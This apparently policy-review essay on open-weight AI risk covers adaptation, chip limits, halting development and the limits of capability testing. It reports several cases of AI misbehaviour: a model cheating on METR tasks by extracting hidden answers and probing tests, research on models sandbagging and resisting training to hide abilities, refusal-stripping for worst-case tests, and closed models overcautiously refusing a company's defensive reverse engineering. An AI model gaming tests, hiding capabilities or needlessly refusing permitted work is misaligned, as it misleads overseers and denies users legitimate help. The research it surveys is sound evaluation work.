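In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Raffi Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, questions how much control closed developers have. He points out that a developer that revokes access can cut off only its own customers, and he thinks the people Amodei fears were never customers. That last claim goes a little too far, since Anthropic has banned accounts over possible biological misuse. But a banned customer can switch to an open model, and then Anthropic can do nothing more.

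### Preparing society

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability, treating its existence and spread as given. They compare it to climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also adjust to the warming that happens anyway.

The main premise of this view is that training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to control a fixed level of capability would therefore have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps eventually private individuals, which supporters of this view consider impractical and undesirable. They also argue that safeguards fail and that restrictions prevent good uses, since a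 model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and further damage follows. Adaptation can make the dangerous use harder (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models, not a replacement.

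Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that keeping dangerous models from spreading is practical only for a limited time. She accepts that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to stop the spread by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She compares their plan to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone who owns a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

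Toner would rather use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when bad actors can get it. If a defence takes three years to build and the buffer lasts one, the defence will be two years late. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier or by delaying their spread, so Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a while but opposes trying to do so indefinitely.

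Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more critical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they ask policymakers to reject non-proliferation and invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm. They argue that malicious actors can ignore licensing rules, and that confining AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure.

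Most of their proposals, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would be useful whatever happens with AI. They also want competition and open releases, so that defenders have good tools, but they admit that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

### A cyberattack on a power grid

One of Bernardi and colleagues' examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose a closed model learns to find serious flaws in power grid software, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later.

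Before the closed model exists, the power company needs an accurate list of the software it runs, and the AI developer needs a way to give trusted defenders early access. During the six months, defenders can use the closed model to find flaws, and software makers can write fixes. By the time the open-weight model appears, the power company needs to have installed the fixes and be able to detect intruders. Hospitals need backup power, and engineers need to have practised restarting the grid. Compensation for victims can wait until after an attack, though it will be quicker if the rules already exist.

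The hardest part may be getting the fixes installed, because a better model can find more flaws but can't make a small power company hire someone to deal with them.

Kapoor and Narayanan return to cyber defence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They observe that freely available automated tools were finding software flaws at a scale no human could match long before language models. Defenders adopted these tools too, and their better access to the systems they were testing gave them an advantage. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that for a period in the early internet, teenagers could take down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk now. Schemes such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants help, but they don't think these are enough.

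### An engineered outbreak

If evaluators expect that models will soon be able to help a novice make a known pathogen, companies that sell synthetic DNA need to be screening their orders before such a model becomes public. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. They reason that an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points without controlling the model.

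Other defences have to exist before an outbreak, whether or not screening works. Toner's list includes stocks of protective equipment, disease monitoring, and facilities that can quickly mass-produce vaccines. A vaccine against the pathogen responsible can only come later, unless researchers have already developed a broader one, such as a universal flu vaccine. Toner says she is not a biosecurity expert and calls her list a sketch.

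A government might buy masks within months, but developing a universal vaccine could take many years and might fail. Toner thought in early 2025 that the buffer for this capability had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

### Whether there is enough time

In 2025 Toner described open models as following closed ones by months or years. A year later Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at "at most a few months", and they argue against restrictions because these would gain so little time. But if the gap is that short, their own proposal, resilience, also has a problem, because society would have only a few months to adapt after a capability appears. Resilience could then work only if much of the preparation happened before anyone had built the dangerous model.

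Governments have a poor record of doing this. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of bodies that have to cooperate, and admit that the American federal government is not known for being good at it. They also acknowledge that attackers can use a new model at once, whereas a hospital has to go through a slow adoption process.

Toner says adaptation could also fail if several threats arrived together, or if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models that are already public much better at hacking. In the second case there might be no buffer. She still thinks preparation is a better approach than restricting access.

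### Limiting chips

People can copy a published method for free, but they still need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes chips as scarce and physically traceable, and concludes that regulating computing power is the only option governments could realistically enforce.

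The best analysis of what this could achieve comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, a developer spends an amount of money *i* on training. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *f_h(i)*, and algorithms convert the operations into performance, *p*:

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Both conversions improve over time. This makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"). It also means a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets keep moving ahead (the "performance effect"). A new capability therefore tends to appear first at a large developer, then at smaller companies and eventually among individuals, but by then the large developer has more advanced capabilities.

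Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms also halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given performance roughly every six and a half months, so a $100 million training run would cost about $2 million three years later. Language models may improve at a different rate, so this is only an illustration.

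Chip limits can make hardware scarcer, but they don't stop algorithms from improving. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps halving every nine months, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 6 × 10^23 in three years. A government that wanted to keep that model's capabilities out of reach would have to make its limit sixteen times stricter by then.

Chip limits therefore seem better at influencing who reaches the frontier than at keeping a particular capability rare. Toner makes the same distinction, calling export controls on chips useless against someone with eight graphics processors in a basement but much more realistic against a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

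Amodei's argument for chip limits is mostly about the frontier as well. He writes in Anthropic's statement that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones. He expects limits to reduce misuse only indirectly, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. This effect could still matter, since Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models.

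There are several ways around chip limits:

- Smugglers can move chips across borders, which Amodei says is already rampant.
- Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch.
- A large developer can publish its weights, and then nobody else has to pay for the training.
- Some dangerous models may never need many chips. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3. They worry that similar biological tools could help people develop weapons.

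Pilz and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion. They want governments to oversee the developers that use the most computing power, which would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". These developers would test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that society can use their lead over other developers to adapt before the capabilities spread.

*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, is more sceptical of chip limits. It argues that as open-weight models improve, adversaries' access to computing power matters less and defenders' ability to harden their systems matters more. Limiting chips and hardening systems are compatible, but an official who expects chip limits to prevent misuse may neglect the hardening.

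### Halting development at the frontier

Some people would stop development before AI reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, so that no such model exists for anyone to download. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt until developers can build such systems safely. The paper's main concern is that AI systems will take over, and it presents a halt as the only acceptable response to that risk. It argues that a halt would also reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so people who don't fear a takeover might still support it.

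Other proposals are less absolute. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers don't think people can prevent it forever, only slow it down until the world is ready. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues especially for "building the brakes", or making sure a halt is possible if stronger evidence of danger appears.

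*We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes both a halt and chip limits. It treats hardware as the only physical choke point in the supply chain, and argues that a moratorium would solve the problem of open models and make an agreement with China verifiable. It also warns that stopping could become politically impossible within a few years.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, explains why many people who worry about AI takeover do not see open-weight models as the immediate problem. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend, including closed developers. Alexander estimates that closed developers are about six months ahead, so a model capable of taking over would probably appear in a closed laboratory first. If that model were safe, it could help people prepare for dangerous open ones during those six months. He is neutral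 about open weights and sees no need to spend political capital on banning them now.

*AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate the ...* replies that careful closed developers can't solve the problem for everyone. Even if Anthropic controls its own models perfectly, someone else could lose control of an open model six to twelve months later. Alexander's argument depends on people making good use of their lead. It is a reason to deal with closed models first, but it gives little reassurance about open models if closed developers fail.

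Under a halt, people could also go on improving the open-weight models they already have, and better algorithms would make it easier to break the agreement in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the political consequences. They think that defending against superintelligence means concentrating power over AI, whereas defending against misuse often means spreading it more widely. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the major risks, so they would not concentrate power to guard against it. Toner is less confident. She argues for adaptation only as a response to misuse, because people have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

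### Who gains from wide access

How much society should rely on preparation depends partly on whether attackers or defenders benefit more when capable models are widely available. The answer may differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

In cyber defence, supporters of open models often cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face investigated the attack with open-weight models after closed ones refused to help. According to CBS News, Claude Opus and Claude Fable had mistaken the company's reverse engineering for an attack.

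Mishcon de Reya stresses how unequal the two sides were. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, so safeguards restricted the victim but not the attacker.

This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need models without the usual restrictions, but weaker evidence that everyone should have them. A closed developer could also have given Hugging Face's security team special access, and Mishcon de Reya itself recommends tiered access with real accountability. But a company under attack can't wait long for approval, and it doesn't need approval to use an open model. Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared to run such a model. A small hospital would probably find it much harder.

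The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, makes a broader case for access. He argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss flaws if they are outside the companies' cyber programmes, while determined attackers can get into frontier models or train open ones further. Against this, Mishcon de Reya notes that defenders have to cover every weakness, while an attacker needs only one.

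To settle this, researchers could give some teams of software maintainers capable models and compare how many flaws they fix with how many similar teams fix without access. The researchers would also need to measure how long hospitals and power companies take to install the fixes, and how soon attackers exploit the same flaws. If most fixes are in place before the attacks start, wide access probably helps defenders. Investigations of real attacks could show how often attackers relied on open-weight models, and whether they could have succeeded without them.

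In biology, Pilz and colleagues give some support to Amodei's argument that weapons could be much quicker to make than vaccines. They point out that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is mainly about the steps before an attack. Both could be right, since medicine may be too slow to keep up with an attacker, but screening and the difficulty of laboratory work may still stop most attackers before they can carry out an attack.

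The most useful evidence would come from controlled trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. If the model helps little with the practical work, Kapoor and Narayanan's position is stronger. If novices succeed much more often with the model, screening matters a great deal, and experts can test it by trying to get suspicious orders past it. Governments can also run exercises to find out how quickly they could detect an outbreak and distribute masks and vaccines.

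Amodei wants models tested before release to answer questions like these. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a hospital installs a fix or how many DNA suppliers check their orders.

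## Whether a test can show what a model cannot do

When a model completes a task in a fair test, the tester knows that it can do that task. When it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have done enough to draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore concludes that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities (it can do at least this much) but not an upper bound (it can do no more).

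If testers cannot get a model to help them make a biological weapon, the test shows only that it did not help those testers, with the tools they had and the effort they put in. This is awkward for people who want testing before release, because they mainly want an upper bound on what the model can do, and hope to learn that it cannot help anyone make such a weapon.

A high score sets a lower bound on how well a model can answer the test questions, but perhaps not on how well it can do the work they are supposed to represent. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models in environments that resemble benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect practice at that kind of test. A model can also raise its score on multiple-choice medical questions by always guessing, which would be inappropriate in a clinic.

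### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose a tester gives a model the same task 100 times, the attempts are independent, and all of them fail. If the model's chance of success in each attempt is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295*

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the tester can put a 95% upper limit of about 3% on its success rate. If the true rate were higher than that limit, 100 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be well below 3%, or zero.

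Three per cent sounds small, but an attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 2.95%, the chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts is:

*1 − (1 − 0.0295)^100 ≈ 0.95*

A hundred failures do not rule out a model that would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the tester would have to show that the success rate per attempt is no more than about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,840 failures in a row. If the attacker can make 1,000 attempts, the tester needs ten times as many failures.

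How worrying this is depends on how much time and effort an attempt takes and whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone looking for a way into a computer system can run each suggestion and see whether it works. In biology, an attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, and a wrong answer can waste all of it. A 3% limit is therefore more reassuring for biological weapons than for hacking, although a single success with a biological weapon could do far more harm.

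The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model given the same instructions a hundred times may make the same mistake each time, so a hundred failures could provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Testers often give a model a hundred different tasks once each instead. The 3% limit then applies to the average success rate over tasks of that kind, and the model might still be good at a few of them.

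More attempts tighten the limit, but only for the set-up the tester used. If someone gives the model a better tool or trains it further, *p* becomes a different number, and the earlier failures put no limit on it. For example, a tester could run a million attempts without a web browser and still not know what the model would do with one.

### Time and repeated attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much some of these choices matter. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks. They let the models work for much longer than usual, summarised earlier work when it became too long, and allowed up to 999 answers per run. They measured run length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

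| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
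| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More tokens helped a lot on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam but hardly at all on two other benchmarks. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems. On HealthBench, longer runs made almost no difference, but letting the models submit several answers raised the score by about 14 points. The lack of improvement from longer runs therefore does not show that the score was close to a real limit.

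Part of this gain comes from the scoring method, which gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even if it could not tell which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, most scores fell. A user who cannot check the answers should therefore expect results closer to the lower scores than to the higher ones, which are available to someone who can. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was correct and by 9 points when they were not.

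On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so AISI did not find the point at which extra tokens stop helping. Newer models also usually scored higher at large token budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A test that keeps last year's budget may therefore understate the abilities of this year's models by more than it understated those of last year's.

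McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* suggests going further in small tests by having people help a model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server. The result is the best performance anyone has seen so far, so it is a lower bound in Barnett and Thiergart's sense, although the paper calls it an "upper bound".

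Weak tests also affect published research on AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines academic papers in five applied fields and describes a "publication elicitation gap", where published results can reflect poor elicitation as well as the model's abilities. It cites a 2024 finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that elicitation made a much bigger difference on certain tasks than changing the model version.

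### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the goal is and what their actions do. People can solve all the games. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people needed, so a score of 60% does not mean the model solved 60% of the games.

In September 2026 the organisation behind the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published two very different scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. (A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the test.) The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains very little of the gap:

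| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information they retain for the model. The Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's earlier reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize could not read, and condensed long histories. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

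OpenAI had complained about the same problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and later its oldest moves too, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI changed both behaviors, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

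ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the other harness to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The second measurement is usually more relevant to whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker has no reason to make the model forget its reasoning. With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A tester who had only the Standard results could easily have thought Astra was still well behind people.

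TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had a different problem when it tested Sol in June 2026, because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

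METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.
- If METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

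The last interval is so wide because leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

When a model cheats on a task, the tester does not learn whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's software engineering ability. If the test is meant to measure hacking ability, obtaining hidden source code is arguably a success. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

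METR still concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This judgement seems sensible, but METR could not have reached it from its own test alone.

### Improvements after training

Testers also cannot try the tools and techniques that people will invent after the test.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much such techniques had helped in the past. They used a quantity called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* performs as well, once improved, as an unimproved model trained with *C′*, then:

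*compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C*

For example, other researchers had trained a fairly small model called Toolformer to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, but the extra training used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

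Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and needed no extra training, though producing the answers took about ten times as much computation. On a mathematics benchmark, generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose the best gave a gain of more than 26. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training.

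Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results, without running experiments, and they do not have much confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often specific to one kind of task, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic does not imply the same gain on other tasks. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since built several of the techniques into their products. The AISI and ARC Prize results from 2026 suggest that further gains are still possible, since current models improve a great deal with more attempts or a better harness.

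### Hidden abilities

In all the cases so far, the testers had not brought out an ability. But a model might also hide one, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do badly on safety tests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. A sufficiently advanced model might also underperform on its own if it recognised that it was being tested and had a reason to fail.

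Greenblatt and colleagues studied the problem by making models whose hidden abilities were known to the researchers. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining errors in code, and an artificial task. The researchers then tried to get the good answers back without the password.

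Further training on correct examples usually recovered the hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training in one subject could also unlock others, even when each subject had its own password. The models that were hardest to unlock had learned from the start of their training to hide the ability, and they needed only two to four times as many examples.

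Greenblatt and colleagues recovered less performance when they used example answers from a weaker model, which were often wrong. They also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any examples. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining errors, but it worked less well in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

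These results are encouraging for testers, but they depend on someone supplying good examples. If a model has a hidden ability that no person or other model has, there may be no examples to train it on. Abilities that researchers hide on purpose may also be easier to recover than those hidden for other reasons.

Unlike the previous experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could work out which models were hiding something. One team gave another five models, two of which underperformed deliberately. After up to 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

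The testers struggled partly because innocent models also behaved strangely. Their scores sometimes rose a lot with different instructions, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. One innocent model was a copy of a small, ordinary model that the first team had padded to look bigger. The testers became suspicious when it did worse than they expected for its apparent size. Measurements of the models' internal activity correctly pointed to one of the two underperformers but also gave false alarms, and the testers did not trust them.

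In a second round, the testers could train the models. They spent up to another 80 person-hours and classified two of the five models correctly, which is still worse than guessing. But training on one correct example of a task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The testers ran out of time to try this on the second model's hidden task, so the researchers confirmed that result afterwards. The same training sometimes improved the other models by about ten points, so it did not reliably identify the underperforming ones.

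This failure matters less than it seems for finding out what a model can do, because an evaluator can train every model on correct examples and measure the result without deciding whether the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. However, they had trained both underperforming models from the same original model, and they warn that real cases may be harder. Training by reward is less reliable, since Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models they had taught to underperform could resist it.

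Another idea comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory problems. On a test of 100 questions with four possible answers each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing. A person who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing would produce a score that low less than one time in a thousand. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes an attempt to use this method to catch small language models hiding what they know.

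The idea did not work on those models, because they did not avoid the right answers when the researchers told them to do badly. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B mostly picked answers by their position in the list instead. Picking by position could itself be a warning sign, but according to the follow-up, a more sophisticated model could imitate both a believable score and a normal pattern of answers.

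*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues mathematically that nobody can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone. It describes testers and models by which inputs they can tell apart. If a model can make every distinction that the tester can, it can work out which inputs look the same to the tester and answer as though it couldn't tell them apart either. A model cannot pretend to make more distinctions than it does, because it has to give the same answer to two inputs that look identical to it, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice. So a test of behaviour can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but never a maximum.

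Mahran's proof assumes that the model remembers nothing from one question to the next, and it does not address whether a real model could imitate another so perfectly. The paper is also a recent preprint by a single author. But its conclusion fits what Taylor and colleagues found. Their testers did badly while they could only observe and question the models, and training helped because it changes the model.

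Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers had trained or told to underperform, so it does not show how often models underperform on their own. The more than 100 contributors to the Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 statement of research priorities led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), take the possibility seriously. One of their priorities is developing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

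### Whether the question has an answer at all

Some people make a much stronger claim, that it is impossible in principle to determine what AI systems can do. They often rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a particular property of behaviour. (The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.)

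For example, no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete a certain file. If such a checker existed, we could also use it to find out whether a program eventually stops. Given a program that never touches the file, such as one that searches for a number with a rare property and stops when it finds one, we could write a new program that runs the search and then deletes the file. The new program would delete the file only if the search stopped, so we could find out whether the search stops by running the checker on the new program. The same method would work for any program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program stops for every program.

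In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligent AI. They asked whether a program will harm people, rather than whether it will delete a file, and concluded that no algorithm can decide this for every program. They argued that this makes it impossible to guarantee that a superintelligence can be contained if it could run any program on information as complex as the state of the world.

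The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that people cannot reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced AI before they appear. One of his reasons is that a less intelligent observer cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do. That is probably true, but people can sometimes work out what a system cannot do even when they cannot predict its exact actions. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, but knows that a grandmaster with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone.

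The theorems are also about procedures that must be right about every program, so they do not rule out establishing facts about one program. A program with a single line that prints "hello", for example, will clearly never delete a file. A checker can be useful even if it sometimes returns "don't know", and engineers who write safety-critical software often restrict the methods they use so that they can prove more about the result.

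Rice's and Turing's proofs also need programs with no limit on time or memory. A language model with fixed weights does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and its input and output have a maximum length. Someone could in principle find out everything such a model does by trying every possible input, but there are far too many to try. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different prompts that are 1,000 tokens long. A model that can write and run its own programs is closer to the programs in those proofs, but if it has only an hour and one computer, the number of things it can do is still finite.

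The theorems do not rule out determining what a particular model with limited resources cannot do. The difficulty is practical, because testers have far too many prompts, tools and kinds of training to try.

Asking what a model cannot do makes sense only with some limit on resources, because if people could add anything they liked, every model could do everything. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

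A developer can therefore make a more modest claim that tests can support. It might report that a model failed in 5,840 independent attempts, after training on correct examples, with the best available tools and ten times the budget of a likely attacker. This would be good evidence about what that attacker could do with the model, but weaker evidence about what a government with far more money could do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets for a similar reason. Results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could do, and results at low budgets indicate what almost anyone could do.

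Evaluators can strengthen a claim that a model cannot do something by testing a version modified to be as dangerous as possible (worst-case testing), or by checking whether the model's results fit a pattern across many public models. Neither method covers techniques that nobody has invented yet. For those, Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", which means applying protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability that seems dangerous.

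With an open-weight model, the buffer would have to cover every improvement people might make while the model is still worth using. Nobody knows how large that buffer would need to be. Davidson and colleagues could not even establish how much existing techniques improve a model when people combine them.

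## Testing a model as others might modify it

A developer cannot know everything people will do to a published model, but it can try some likely modifications before release. In worst-case testing, testers make a model as capable as they can in a dangerous field, then measure its capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this a crucial step for open-weight releases.

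Testing only the published version of a model can be very misleading. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it scored well above human experts after OpenAI's researchers removed its refusals and trained it further. They point out that the developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, mainly reported how often the models refused unsafe requests.

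### The range of versions

Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of people by what they can do with a model's weights. Ordinary users run whatever they can download, and skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the model's original developer.

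These groups also share their work. If a professional team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can run it without knowing how the team did it. A developer therefore can't rely on most users lacking the skill to modify its model. It has to consider the most dangerous version that anyone is likely to share, as well as versions that a capable group might make and keep to itself.

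Nobody can build and test every modified version of a model. Worst-case testing covers some of the most dangerous versions, in the hope that most others will be less capable. Testers need at least one version for each field, since a model trained to be good at virology may be no better at hacking.

Tse and colleagues write that such tests give "tighter upper bounds" on what others could extract from the weights. The bounds are tighter than any that a test of the published version can provide, but they are still estimates, because they reflect only the best these testers managed. Someone else might do better, for the reasons in the previous section.

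Tse and colleagues also want developers to estimate, before training begins, how much more dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows as models get larger, so a developer planning a larger model should expect tests to understate its danger by more if it still refuses harmful requests.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, in biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because the model was far from dangerous in that area and they doubted that a little extra training would change this.

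"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues first made a version that almost never refused, and checked that it did as well as before on general science questions. They then trained one version for each field, with a method that rewards a model for completing tasks. They trained the biology version with specialist material and a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on hacking puzzles. They published only this outline and did not release the modified weights, which gives attackers less help but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

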